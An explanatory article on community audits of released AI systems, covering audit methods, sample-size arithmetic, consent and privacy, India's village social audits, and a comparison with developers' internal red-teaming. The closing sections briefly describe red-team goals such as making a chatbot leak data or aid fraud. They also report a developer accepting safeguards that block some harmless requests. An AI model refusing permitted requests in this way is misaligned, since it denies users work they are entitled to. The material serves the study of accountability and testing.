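# Community Audits of AI Systems After Release

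## What a community audit of a released system is

A community audit is a test of an AI or other algorithmic system in which the people the system affects help set the questions, gather the evidence or judge the results. The system is already in use when the audit starts. It may be a public chatbot, or software that works out of public view, such as a program that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. Participants often work with researchers, who provide the statistics and programming.

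A community audit is a kind of algorithm audit, which is repeated, planned testing of a system's inputs and outputs to learn how it behaves and whom it harms. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa et al., 2021) describes the core method as querying an algorithm repeatedly and drawing conclusions from its outputs. Repetition matters because many systems tailor their output to the person, so only further tests can show whether one user's strange result is part of a pattern. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed et al., 2024) adds that auditors must be separate from the team that built the system and must hold a particular system to a stated expectation, with accountability as the aim. By this standard, a fairness study of a model that the researchers trained for the purpose is not an audit. The word "community" specifies who should ask the questions, which neither definition does.

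### What an auditor can see

In black-box testing, the auditor sees only what goes into a system and what comes out. Danaé Metaxa's group at the University of Pennsylvania used this method to test chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, on abortion law. As Metaxa explains in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the group collected thousands of answers to questions that real people might ask and compared them with its own dataset of the law in each US state. Accuracy averaged about 78%, but ranged from 44% in North Dakota to 99% in Vermont and was lower in states with tighter restrictions. The group did not need the companies' permission or code. A limitation of testing from outside is that a pattern in the answers does not by itself reveal its cause.

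In white-box testing, auditors can examine the code and the data. Reddit, the discussion site, for example, published most of the code that ranks its posts but withheld part of it to frustrate spammers. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, report that expert programmers read the published code and disagreed in public about what it did. One of the programmers' main tactics was to feed data into the code and watch what happened, which is close to black-box testing. Sandvig and colleagues argue more generally that no line in a modern program explicitly states that it will treat one race worse than another, and that when an algorithm weighs many variables at once, a reader can hardly predict its output without putting in actual values. The discrimination may lie in the combination of an algorithm and its data, so an auditor who has only the code may learn little.

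Community auditors seldom have inside access to the system they audit. Metaxa points out that a company under financial audit has to hand over its books, whereas AI auditors mostly work without the consent of the company they examine. The Eticas Foundation, which runs audits with civil society groups, has had the same experience. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, lists the lack of internal data and technical documents among the hardest parts of the work.

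### From housing tests to algorithm audits

The method descends from the audit study, a field experiment that social scientists devised to detect discrimination. In the paired-tester version, researchers send two people who are closely matched except in one trait, such as race or sex, to ask about the same flat or job. In the correspondence version, they send employers two equivalent résumés, one under the name Emily and the other under the name Lakisha. Sandvig and colleagues credit the first such studies to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s, while Metaxa dates the tradition to the civil rights movement of the 1960s. Researchers kept the designs simple because the results had to persuade judges. They assigned résumés by coin toss and reported plain percentages. Paired testers gave less certain results than résumés because two people always differ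 in more than one respect.

In its basic form, this design involves renters and job-seekers only as hired testers. But Galdon-Clavell and colleagues argue that audits explicitly concerned with racial equity have a strong convention of involving the people who face the discrimination. They also trace their approach to supply chain auditing, where Diana Auret and Stephanie Barrientos published a guide to "participatory social auditing" in 2004. In that tradition, workers help examine their own working conditions, on the principle that auditors do research with participants, not on them or for them.

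At least one computer system had also been audited by then. SABRE, the reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960, let travel agents book seats on many airlines but tended to list American's flights first, even when they were longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Rival airlines compiled evidence of the pattern, and US regulators investigated. American's president told them that the airline had built the system to favour its own flights. In 1984 the regulator required the operator of every such system to disclose its ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

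Sandvig and colleagues open their 2014 paper with SABRE and go on to adapt the audit study to online platforms. The target changes in the move. A housing study estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, and no single landlord mattered much, but an algorithm audit goes after one named platform with the means and the motive to resist. They set out five designs:

1. In a code audit, the researcher obtains the algorithm and studies it.
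2. In a noninvasive user audit, users answer questions about their normal use or share records of it. Because the researcher manipulates nothing, causes are hard to establish, and people misremember.
3. In a scraping audit, a script sends the platform repeated queries and saves the results.
4. In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users through false accounts whose traits the researcher controls.
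5. In a crowdsourced or collaborative audit, human testers take the place of those programs.

They thought the fifth was the most promising, partly for a legal reason. They found it absurd that US computer-crime law put researchers at risk for running automated queries against a platform's wishes but seemed unlikely to apply to a person who typed the same queries by hand. In the crowdsourced version, researchers pay people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to run set searches and send in the results. (Galdon-Clavell and colleagues use "crowdsourcing" differently, for volunteers who hand over records of their ordinary use.) In the collaborative version, the testers are volunteers who care about the problem. The closest example in 2014 was BiddingForTravel, a website where customers of the travel company Priceline posted their bids for hotel rooms and whether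 the bids had succeeded. The customers pooled these reports and came to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as advice was false, but their method was informal and the suspicion remained an allegation.

*Auditing AI* (Sandvig, Aidinoff and colleagues, 2026), a short introduction to the field by eleven authors writing as the Marquand House Collective, defines an AI audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the core claims, expectations or standards that attach to a system (quoted in Diakopoulos, 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior*). This definition is broader than the method's original focus on detecting discrimination, so it also covers checking a vendor's claim about accuracy. Matias (2026), one of the eleven, writes in *Book: Auditing AI* that the book is for business and nonprofit leaders, lawyers, officials and journalists, as well as anyone who wonders whether a piece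 of software is doing what it should. According to Guillaud (2026), in *Auditer l’IA*, auditing has become the main way to regulate AI, and he worries that it may become the only one and grow less effective with use. Diakopoulos is more measured, writing that audits produce information that somebody else has to act on.

### Who takes part, and how far

For many systems, the users and the people affected are different people. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues give the example of software that screens CVs. Its user is the recruiter, who reads the ranking. The applicant, who may never learn that the software exists, is a decision subject, meaning a person about whom a system produces a score or a decision. SABRE's users were travel agents, but it did much of its damage to rival airlines. HASTAC's review of *Auditing AI* (2026) retells a case from the book in which auditors examined a formula for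 deciding which patients should come first for a kidney transplant and found disparities by age, gender, geography and race. The patients were affected by the formula but did not use it.

The distinction also affects what people can test. A chatbot's user can ask it the same question fifty times with small changes, but a job applicant gets one rejection and cannot rerun the software with a different surname. People auditing on behalf of decision subjects therefore have to get their evidence from interviews, official records or the applicants' own files. Birhane and colleagues cite an audit of child welfare algorithms that Brown and colleagues conducted through workshops with front-line workers and affected families.

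People can take part in an audit to four degrees. The lowest is supplying data. They may do this through data donation, which means voluntarily handing over their own records. This is easier in the European Union, where people have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The second degree is scripted testing, in which people use the system as the auditors have laid down in advance and can report what they notice along the way. The third is joint design, in which community members help choose what to test and how. For instance, they might specify the invented users in a sock puppet audit so that these resemble people they know. The fourth is leading the audit, in which community members pick the system, decide what would count as harm and direct the analysis, with or without expert help. BiddingForTravel's members led their audit without researchers.

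The audit method does not determine how much a community participates. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues rank seven methods by how directly communities take part, with scripted tests by real users at the top and source code review at the bottom. Yet they note that the community may help write the script or may only perform it. These roles are very different, because a scripted test can cover only the questions its writer thought of.

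US health systems used an algorithm to select patients for extra care by predicting each patient's future costs. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) report in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs well, but cost was the wrong target. An audit that accepted this target and checked only how well the algorithm met it could have passed the system, so Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who set the objective and who can contest the result.

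More participation is not always better. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues object that audits led by individual users shift the work onto people who may lack the technical knowledge to build a case, and exclude those with poor access to digital tools. They prefer a partnership in which the auditor and the community each lead on the parts they know best.

It is hard to decide whether testing by paid crowd workers who follow a company's script counts as a community audit. Suppose a developer hires five hundred people through an online marketplace, gives each of them the same list of prompts for its chatbot and collects the answers. The developer chose them because they were available, whether or not the chatbot affects them, and they have no say in the questions or the verdict. The exercise still looks like public participation because many ordinary people take part. Birhane and colleagues class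 auditors who have a contract with the company they examine as internal, and they would not call the exercise an audit at all if the company's engineering team ran it.

A community audit can use paid workers. If a tenants' association wrote the script for testing software that screens renters and paid five hundred workers to carry it out, the result would be a community audit, because affected people had set the questions. A delivery company might instead pay its own couriers to run set tests on the app that assigns their jobs. If the auditors are independent of the app's engineers, this also meets the definition, because affected people gather the evidence, but only at the second degree, and a reader of the findings would want to know that the company wrote the script. An audit run by volunteers is not necessarily a community audit. Sandvig and colleagues imagined collaborative auditors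 who would take on identities other than their own, so a collaborative audit may include nobody whom the system harms.

### What release changes

Birhane and colleagues distinguish audits before deployment, audits during a cycle of redesign and limited re-release, and audits after wide adoption. Community audits of released systems belong to the last group. Before release, a developer can use internal red-teaming, in which its staff or contractors try to make the system fail, but these testers have to imagine how the public will use it, and after release people use it in ways no one planned for.

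In 2012 some YouTube uploaders found that they could draw viewers and advertising money by marking their videos as "responses" to popular clips on topical subjects and putting their cleavage in the preview picture. YouTube's recommendation algorithm treated the link as a sign of relevance. Sandvig and colleagues suggest that people who looked for political news may have ended up with a stream of such pictures, though they concede that nobody had studied the effect. The designers did not intend this, and the problem could not have arisen until uploaders had a reason to exploit the feature. Audits that experts run outside everyday use are prone to miss such problems. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen and colleagues (2021) argue that most methods in the literature work this way and therefore often fail to reveal serious harms.

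Release also puts a system among people who decide what to do with its output. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews "system integration audits", which examine a model's connections with other software, workplaces and society. In one audit of a child protection algorithm, the auditors studied how social workers adjusted or kept their own risk scores alongside the algorithm's. A test of the algorithm alone would not have covered how risk scores are turned into decisions about families.

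An audit's finding holds for the version that the auditors tested, and later updates can make it out of date. A researcher reported in 2010 that Google always placed its own health service first in searches on health topics. After the publicity, Google changed the algorithm, and anyone who then repeated the test would have found nothing. Many products now run on another company's model, so they can also change when that supplier alters the model. People who use a system every day may be the first to notice that it has changed.

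These advantages come late, because any harm has already reached someone by the time a community audits the system. Outside auditors also have weak protection. Birhane and colleagues warn that these auditors struggle to get the information they need and may face retaliation from the company once they publish.

### How often users lead

The review by Davis and colleagues may overstate how often end users lead audits. They screened 4,259 documents, kept the 58 that treated system integration as central to an audit, and report that end users "assume lead auditing roles" in 23 of them (39.7%). But earlier in the same passage they give 39.7% as the share of documents in which end users have a significant part of any kind, so the number may measure involvement rather than leadership. Their examples include both the "end-user audit", in which communities without technical training lead a large investigation,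 and the "co-audit", in which a tool helps a person double-check AI-generated content. The co-audit is closer to proofreading than to holding a company to account.

The figure comes from a narrow literature of English-language documents from 2019 to 2024, most of them journal articles and conference papers, with healthcare the largest field of application. Nearly two-thirds propose an audit method without applying an existing one, so many of the users counted as leading audits do so only in proposals. Close to three-quarters take an internal approach, so at least eight or so of the 23 documents with end users must describe internal audits. Davis and colleagues caution that academic databases may under-represent grassroots and community work, so the figure could miss many audits that affected people lead. End users in this literature may well be doctors or caseworkers, and the review does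 not separately count the patients and families they serve.

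## How a community audit is run, step by step

The Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) divides an audit into nine steps, six for planning and three for execution. "Adversarial" means that the auditors work without the cooperation of the company or agency that runs the system. A community's complaint may prompt the audit, but affected people formally join only at the fifth step, after the auditors have chosen a system and formed suspicions about it. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues later rewrote the steps so that communities take part from the start. According to the Eticas Foundation's *Latest News*, its 2026 guide builds directly on the 2023 one and illustrates the approach with six cases from four countries.

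Suppose a grocery delivery app serves two districts of a city, Hillside and Riverside, and people in Riverside complain that it keeps rejecting their orders.

### Planning the audit

The first step is choosing a system. Community members say which software is causing them trouble, and the auditor looks through research, press reports and public registers of algorithms for signs that others have had the same experience. There are many candidates in Latin America and the Caribbean, where a regional study cited in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) found 234 documented public-sector systems and almost no evaluation of them. The auditor then quickly checks four things: whether outsiders can use any part of the system, whether public records describe it, whether the auditor can reach the people it affects, and whether anyone can observe what goes in or comes out. The Eticas Foundation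 continues if at least one of these is true. The auditor finishes this step with a named system and at least one possible source of evidence. The delivery app passes because anyone can place an order and see whether the app accepts it.

The next step is contextual analysis. The auditor reads what others have written about the system and interviews technical experts and people who know the field. Community members describe what happens to them and correct the auditor's guesses. The result is a short list of hypotheses about harm. For example, the app might refuse Riverside orders because it predicts they will be small, or because few couriers live nearby. The Eticas Foundation wants auditors to consider groups that earlier tests left out. It chose to audit an insurer's face-analysis tool after finding that researchers had tested such software on women and people of colour but not on people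 with disabilities that affect the face. Its list of biases to look for includes "techno-solutionist bias", the failure to ask whether the job needed an algorithm.

The third step, stakeholder mapping, lists everyone who builds, buys, operates, regulates, uses or is affected by the system. The auditor can compile much of this list from documents, and the community adds what is missing, such as which manager at the app's local depot can overrule a refusal. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues suggest a second map of who has power over whom, which becomes useful once the community wants something changed. These first three steps can come in any order, depending on whether the auditor or the community made contact first.

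The fourth step is a feasibility assessment, which ends in a decision to go ahead or stop. The auditor lists the available data, judges whether the data could answer the question, and checks the law and the platform's terms of service. Community members know the system's bugs, remember how it has changed and can sometimes predict its output. They may also have records that no official body keeps. For example, a Spanish Roma organisation gave the Eticas Foundation the locations of settlements for a study of ride-hailing apps. Eticas concedes that an audit may have to wait if no lawful source of evidence turns up.

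In alliance building, the auditor makes a formal agreement with people from the affected community or with an organisation that represents them. The Eticas Foundation recommends a contract that sets out each side's duties, credit for the partner in the report and, where possible, payment for its time. The partner brings contacts and trust that an outsider could take years to build. Its staff may also conduct the interviews, as the Ana Bella Foundation did with survivors of domestic violence for Eticas's audit of a Spanish police risk tool. An organisation can still represent the community poorly. If the Riverside partner is a tenants' association, the auditor may never hear from homeowners, or from tenants who fell out with the association.

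The last planning step is method design, which produces a written plan with a scope, research questions, methods and a timetable. A research question should contain a claim that the evidence could prove wrong. "The app is unfair to Riverside" is too vague to test, but evidence could disprove "In March and April the app refused a larger share of orders from Riverside than of identical orders from Hillside." The auditor and the community set the scope together, and Galdon-Clavell and colleagues advise them to fit it to how the community plans to use the findings. A lawsuit, for instance, may need evidence about particular people, while a campaign for a new rule may need a city-wide percentage.

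### Seven ways of gathering evidence

The plan includes one or more of seven methods. They are listed here as Galdon-Clavell and colleagues rank them, from the most direct community participation to the least.

In an experimental user audit, real people run scripted tests. For example, volunteers in both districts might order the same groceries at the same minute. This method suits systems that need a person present, such as face analysis, and traits that a computer program cannot fake. Recruiting people with the right characteristics is hard, so these audits tend to be small.

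In crowdsourcing, volunteers share records of their ordinary use, either by downloading their order histories or by installing a browser extension that records what they see. The method fits platforms that let users export their data, and it comes closest to what users experience. But volunteers are seldom representative of all users, and someone has to repair the extension whenever the platform changes its pages. The records also do not explain why a gap exists. Riverside customers might have more orders refused because they order later in the evening, when the app refuses more orders everywhere.

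Ethnography means observation, interviews and surveys. It suits audits on behalf of people subject to a system's decisions, such as prisoners or benefits applicants. An auditor can learn from interviews that staff never question a score, or that the people scored do not know it exists, but not how often the system is wrong. The Eticas Foundation warns that experiences differ between groups, so the auditor should interview people from a representative range of groups.

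A comparative output audit compares a system's predictions with what later happened, or its performance with that of another system or a benchmark. It suits public-sector risk scores for which both predictions and outcomes are on record. Communities can help if they have kept their own records over a long period, but partial records limit what the audit can conclude. For example, a register of people who came to serious harm can show how many of them the software had rated as low risk, but not how many people rated as high risk came to no harm.

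Sock puppets (false accounts) suit services that personalise their output, because the auditor can change one trait of an account and keep the rest the same. Eticas studied political videos on TikTok by training nine accounts with different attitudes to migration in US cities with different political leanings. It recorded the first 20 videos recommended to each account at intervals around the 2022 midterm elections. However, a new account lacks a real person's cookies and history, and a platform that detects it may return unusual results.

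Scraping works for search engines, online shops and other services open to anyone, and its repeated queries can produce large samples. People can send the queries quickly with a script, though this may break the law or the platform's terms, or slowly by hand, which requires no technical training. Community members mostly advise and observe.

Code review is used in the rare cases when a company publishes its code or a court orders its disclosure. It shows most conclusively how the software works, but the community again does little beyond advising.

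The Eticas Foundation recommends combining a method that observes the system with one that examines its effects on people. The categories overlap. The foundation's 2023 guide classifies its insurance audit as an experimental user audit, but Galdon-Clavell and colleagues describe the same audit as crowdsourcing.

Eticas chooses among the methods mainly by what data the auditors can get. O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson, in *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, first ask what kind of system is being audited. Their prototype, a clickable diagram, directs auditors of predictive systems to questions of bias and fairness, and auditors of generative systems to false or offensive content. It then divides audits by whether access to the system is transparent, translucent or opaque. Asking about the type of system is a sensible addition, since the Eticas methods were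 developed on recommendation feeds, prices and risk scores. A chatbot's answer can't be checked against a later outcome, so auditors need some other standard, such as a lawyer's reading of the statute.

### How much data is enough

Data collection, the seventh step, produces the raw evidence and a note of whose experience that evidence leaves out. The Eticas Foundation tells auditors to check that they have "gathered sufficient data", but its steps don't explain how to calculate how much is sufficient. Auditors should calculate the amount they need before they begin.

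In the invented example, suppose that the app really refuses 10% of orders in Hillside and 20% in Riverside. The auditors do not know this, but they have decided that they want to be able to detect a gap of that size. They also choose two error rates. At the conventional 5% significance level, an audit of an app that treated both districts alike would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. With 80% power, an audit would detect the real gap 80% of the time. The number of orders needed in each district is

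n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. With rates of 0.10 and 0.20 this becomes

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve. If many teams ran this audit with 196 orders per district, their measured gaps would scatter around the true 10 points with a standard error of about 3.6 points. To be significant at the 5% level, a measured gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, which is 7 points. The true gap lies 3 points above that threshold, or 0.84 standard errors, and about 80% of the teams would therefore measure a gap above it. With only 50 orders per district the threshold rises to about 14 points, and roughly seven teams in ten would miss the gap. Smaller gaps need far more data. To distinguish 10% from 15%, the auditors would need about 680 orders in each district. (Some calculators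 use a slightly different formula and give 199 instead of 196.)

Some records will be unusable because a volunteer ordered the wrong basket or lost the screenshot. If half are unusable, the auditors must collect 196 ÷ 0.5 = 392 orders per district, or 784 altogether. This correction works only if accepted and refused orders are equally likely to be lost. If volunteers photograph refusals but forget to photograph accepted orders, the measured refusal rate will be too high, and collecting more orders won't fix it.

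The formula also assumes that the orders are independent, and repeated orders by one person are not. If the app has flagged somebody's account, the auditors learn little more from ten refusals of that person than from one. The simplest plan is to take one usable order from each of 196 people in each district. If people place several orders, the auditors can multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of orders per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. With five orders each and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 3, so each district needs 588 usable orders from about 118 people. Orders placed in the same hour may also be linked, because a courier shortage affects them all. Volunteers in both districts should therefore order at matching times, spread over many days.

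### Consent and personal records

Volunteers should sign a consent form before they hand over any data. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues say the form should explain what data the auditor will collect and why, where and for how long the auditor will store it, and who else will receive it. The Eticas Foundation says it should also explain any risks of taking part. For example, a delivery courier's employer could recognise the courier's account in the published data.

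In the European Union, volunteers can obtain evidence that the auditor could not. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them the right to a copy of their personal data, along with supplementary information. In the example, each volunteer could request the record of their own orders and refusals from the app and pass it to the auditors. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues point out that many countries outside the EU have similar laws. The right belongs to individuals, so a comparison between districts needs enough people in both to make the request. It also covers only their own data, so a Riverside resident cannot use it to find out how the app treated someone in Hillside.

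Audits for discrimination often need data that the GDPR treats as sensitive, such as ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and trade union membership. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend removing names, addresses, workplaces, occupations and salaries, replacing birth dates with ages, and using ranges or averages where exact figures are unnecessary. They also recommend leaving out the highest and lowest values, since an unusually large salary can identify the person who earns it.

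Such measures can destroy the evidence. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues suggest replacing postcodes with the name of the local authority, but Hillside and Riverside belong to the same city, so the audit could no longer compare them. The auditors would have to keep a coarser label, "Hillside" or "Riverside", and accept some risk that a neighbour recognises an entry. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues also recommend gated access, in which the public sees only aggregated or synthetic data and other researchers apply for the originals under a licence. This is hard to reconcile with their call for audits to be reproducible, with code, data and instructions open at least to the participating community. For a small group, such as people with a rare condition in one town, an audit probably cannot provide both full openness and privacy.

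### From data to demands

The eighth step is analysis. The auditor runs the statistical tests and sorts the interview material by theme. Community members should lead in interpreting what an experience meant, and the auditor should explain the technical part well enough for them to challenge it. For instance, a Riverside resident might know that the app stopped serving one estate for a week after a robbery, which would explain a cluster of refusals.

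The Eticas Foundation advises auditors who find no bias to ask how they can refine their method. This is reasonable if the sample was too small, but auditors who keep trying new comparisons will eventually find a difference by chance. If a fair system goes through 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Auditors can guard against this by writing down the main comparison before they collect data and reporting any comparisons they think of later as leads for a new audit.

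In the ninth step, the auditor recommends changes for the developer to make and suggests questions for regulators, and the community judges whether the changes would solve its problem. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues want the results in a form that community leaders can use, such as charts and plain figures. They also recommend a further phase of action, such as advocacy campaigns, lawsuits and teaching people their rights.

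Partners may disagree about the goal. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025) describes investigators who work with affected people to seek "an end to abusive systems", which is a different aim from improving error rates. People in Riverside presumably want the app to deliver their groceries, but people whom a welfare agency's software has flagged as likely fraudsters may want the agency to switch the software off. A report full of technical improvements would then work against them. It is better for partners to agree on the goal when they design the audit than when they write the report.

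### The Indian social audit

The organisation under audit can refuse to take part in any of the nine steps. India, by contrast, has a form of public audit that officials must attend. It grew out of the national rural employment guarantee, a 2005 law that promised rural households 100 days of paid public work a year. Villagers check whether the government's records of the work are true.

In *Social Audits of AI*, Kumar and Khullar divide the process into five stages: information gathering, record verification, claim facilitation, public hearing, and resolution and action. In the first stage, facilitators collect the official documents. For city building projects, India's Ministry of Housing and Urban Affairs provides a standard form for requesting them under the country's right-to-information law.

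The Government of India's *Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Audit of Schemes Rules, 2011* explain how to verify a project's records. Facilitators contact the workers named in the muster rolls, which list who worked and what they earned. They visit the site, measure the road or pond, and compare it with the recorded quantity. They also compare the cash book with bank statements, and invoices with what the project bought. A muster roll that credits someone with 14 days of work is easy to test, because that person can say how many days they worked and how much money they received.

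Claim facilitation helps people get what they are owed while the audit is still under way. The Ministry of Labour and Employment's *Framework for implementation of social audit of BOCW Acts*, which applies the method to construction workers, lists informing people of their entitlements as an objective. The ministry's *Draft framework for social audit on implementation of BOCW Act* requires officials to set up desks on the day of the hearing to accept registrations and claims, and to give a dated receipt for each. The Eticas steps include nothing like this. A Riverside resident who contributed ten refused orders would appear in the statistics but might get no groceries or refund.

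The facilitators then present their findings to the gram sabha, the village assembly. The Government of India's 2011 rules require elected village officials and everyone who runs the scheme to attend and answer questions, and they allow any villager to speak. Vikaspedia's *Social Audit Gram Sabha in MGNREGA*, a page on a government information portal, advises meeting in a neutral place and giving workers and officials the same seating, either all carpets or all chairs.

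In the last stage, the social audit unit posts its report on the village notice board in the local language. The next audit opens with a reading of what officials have done since the previous one. The rules require an audit every six months, so an official who ignores a finding has to face the same assembly again. An Eticas audit has no set date for a second audit, so the developer can wait for attention to fade.

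*Auditing by the People*, from the Accountability Research Center, reports that these rules have been implemented unevenly across India, a problem the national auditor raised in 2011. The state of Telangana has done better. Pande (2022), in *State led Social Audits*, describes more than a decade of uninterrupted audits there, organised by a semi-autonomous agency. Telangana's success may therefore owe as much to its agency as to the five stages.

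According to the Press Information Bureau, a new employment Act passed in December 2025 replaces the 2005 one and raises the guarantee to 125 days. It still requires a social audit at least once every six months. Hindustan Times' *Ombudspersons must attend at least 3 gram sabhas a month* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the government ordered district ombudspersons to attend at least three of the hearings a month. Vikaspedia's *Viksit Bharat G RAM G Act 2025* says the new Act allows AI and biometric checks to be used to spot irregularities, so village assemblies may soon have to question decisions that software helped to make.

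Kumar and Khullar of the Georgia Institute of Technology propose applying social audits to AI with Noora Health, a nonprofit that teaches families to care for patients. The two organisations previously worked together on *Nurturing Capabilities* (Khullar, Nalin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate AI from its users' point of view. The new plan combines interviews, analysis of how people talk about the system, tests of the algorithm and study of its usage logs. Kumar and Khullar scheduled a framework for February 2026, a pilot for July and the release of findings from September, with conference papers to follow in 2027. Khullar's January CV (Khullar, 2026) lists a $50,000 research grant but no publication on social audits. The dates planned for 2026 have passed, and the team does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026.

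In a village audit, a labourer can check the muster roll against their own memory of the days they worked, but few patients could tell from memory that a health chatbot's advice was wrong, and none would know what their risk score should have been. An AI social audit would therefore need some other record for the assembly to check, such as a nurse's review of the chatbot's answers. It would also need someone with the authority to make the developer attend. The 2011 rules give village assemblies that power over public officials, but a company that sells software to a clinic doesn't have to attend unless the contract or a new law requires it.

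## How it differs from red-teaming inside the developer

A developer can test its own AI system without anyone's permission and before the public has access. Its attempts to make the system fail are called red-teaming, after military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy and a "blue team" defends. In an AI company, the blue team is the engineers who build and repair the safeguards, often the same people who trained the model.

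Red-teaming is only part of how developers test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three methods: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and "adversarial auditing", the closest of the three to red-teaming.

### Who decides what inside a company

A developer's own policy can determine what its red team tests for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, measures risk against the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what a model can do. There are two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its model had crossed only the first. These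 thresholds concern catastrophes, so wrong advice about disability benefits would have to come up under one of the card's broader headings, such as user wellbeing or bias.

Most of the testers worked at Anthropic, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also tested how far the model could automate AI research. Its findings agreed with Anthropic's. The results affected the release. Fable 5.1 went on general sale with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, went only to vetted customers. Because the model was better at hacking than its predecessors, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that the safeguards would block some harmless requests.

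Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, describe a less orderly process. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, and used the first two interviews to refine their questions. Of the 15 people in the formal study, six worked at technology companies, two at outside red-teaming firms, two on government projects and five at universities.

Eleven participants reported that red-teaming started only after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes came just before public release. By then, a serious finding means expensive rework and a delayed product. On the fifth day of a test, one contractor's boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win. Another contractor's team found a serious weakness in weather-prediction software that the defenders could not fix, and the leadership ordered the team to stop its attacks.

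Managers and regulators often chose what red teams tested for. On one social media company's team, four people each watched for a different set of keywords and discussed little beyond their lists. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand restricted terms and checked whether the chatbot would produce them. Such a test has a clear pass mark, but it doesn't catch false advice that contains none of the listed terms.

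Few of the red-teamers drew on research with users. When Ren and colleagues asked them whom they were trying to protect, the answers ranged from teenagers to "only consumers" of the company's own shopping platform. One company brought users into its red team, but it picked aggressive ones and had them act as attackers.

More than half the participants had less than a year's experience, and the researchers recruited some participants through others. The study also relies on participants' own accounts of their employers. It is good evidence of how pressure can weaken a red team, but it cannot establish how common this is, especially at the large American laboratories.

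### The two practices compared

| | Internal red-teaming | Community audit of a released system |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Usually late in development, before release | After release, when people may already depend on the system |
| Choice of target | Managers, company policy and regulators' lists | Affected people, often together with an auditor |
| Access | Can include unreleased versions, internal workings and usage logs | Mostly inputs and outputs, plus records that people donate |
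| Hostile or ordinary use | Mainly hostile: testers try to force a failure | Mainly ordinary: people ask for what they need |
| Single failure or measured pattern | One failure that engineers can reproduce may be enough | Usually a measured pattern or a set of documented cases |
| Ownership of the report | The company, which chooses what to publish | The auditors and their community partners |
| Power to fix | Direct: the company can change the system or delay its release | Indirect: the auditors have to persuade the company or a regulator |

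The table describes typical cases, but developers also measure patterns with their fixed tests, and a single well-documented case can start a community audit. Community auditors still need more evidence than developers do, because a company can dismiss one bad answer from a member of the public as a fluke, while an engineer can often repair a fault after seeing it once.

### A benefits chatbot tested both ways

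Suppose a welfare agency buys a chatbot for its website from a vendor, who built it on another company's model. In this invented country, disabled people who receive a mobility allowance keep it if they take a job, but a separate sickness benefit stops when the claimant starts work. The chatbot sometimes confuses the two. When asked whether "employment affects eligibility for the mobility allowance", it answers wrongly 4% of the time. But few claimants talk like that. They ask whether they will lose their money if they do a few hours in a café, and the chatbot wrongly says yes 25% of the time.

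The vendor's red team would probably try to make the chatbot insult disabled people, reveal another claimant's details or help with a fraudulent claim. It might also test how the chatbot responds to a claimant who mentions suicide. These tests could well uncover serious faults, which the vendor could fix before launch.

The red team might also ask 20 questions about work and benefits, worded as on the agency's website. If 4% of the answers to such questions are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing no error is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. With 40 questions, the chance is still about 20%. If the 20 questions are instead in claimants' own words and the error rate is 25%, the chance is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. The red team would probably gain more from a few conversations with claimants than from another week of testing in official language.

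Experts can be poor substitutes for users. A welfare lawyer hired by the vendor would recognise a misstated rule, but might approve an answer that gives the correct rule in its fourth paragraph, by which time a claimant using a screen reader may have stopped listening. In a similar case, one participant in the study by Ren and colleagues worked on a therapy chatbot with advice from psychologists. The psychologists' questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot presented them, so the company used shorter versions.

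A community audit might begin when a disability organisation notices that several members have turned down work because of what the chatbot told them. Members donate their conversations, and a welfare adviser checks each answer against the rules. The organisation then sends the chatbot 200 questions in official language and the same 200 in everyday language. It should find about 8 wrong answers in the first set and 50 in the second, a difference too large to be explained by chance. It can also document the wages people gave up and the allowances they stopped claiming.

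The organisation would probably miss a leak of personal data, because its members could hardly search for one lawfully. It could not tell whether the model, the agency's documents or the vendor's software caused the confusion. It might also never hear from the people who were most misled, since someone who believed the chatbot and declined a job has no reason to complain.

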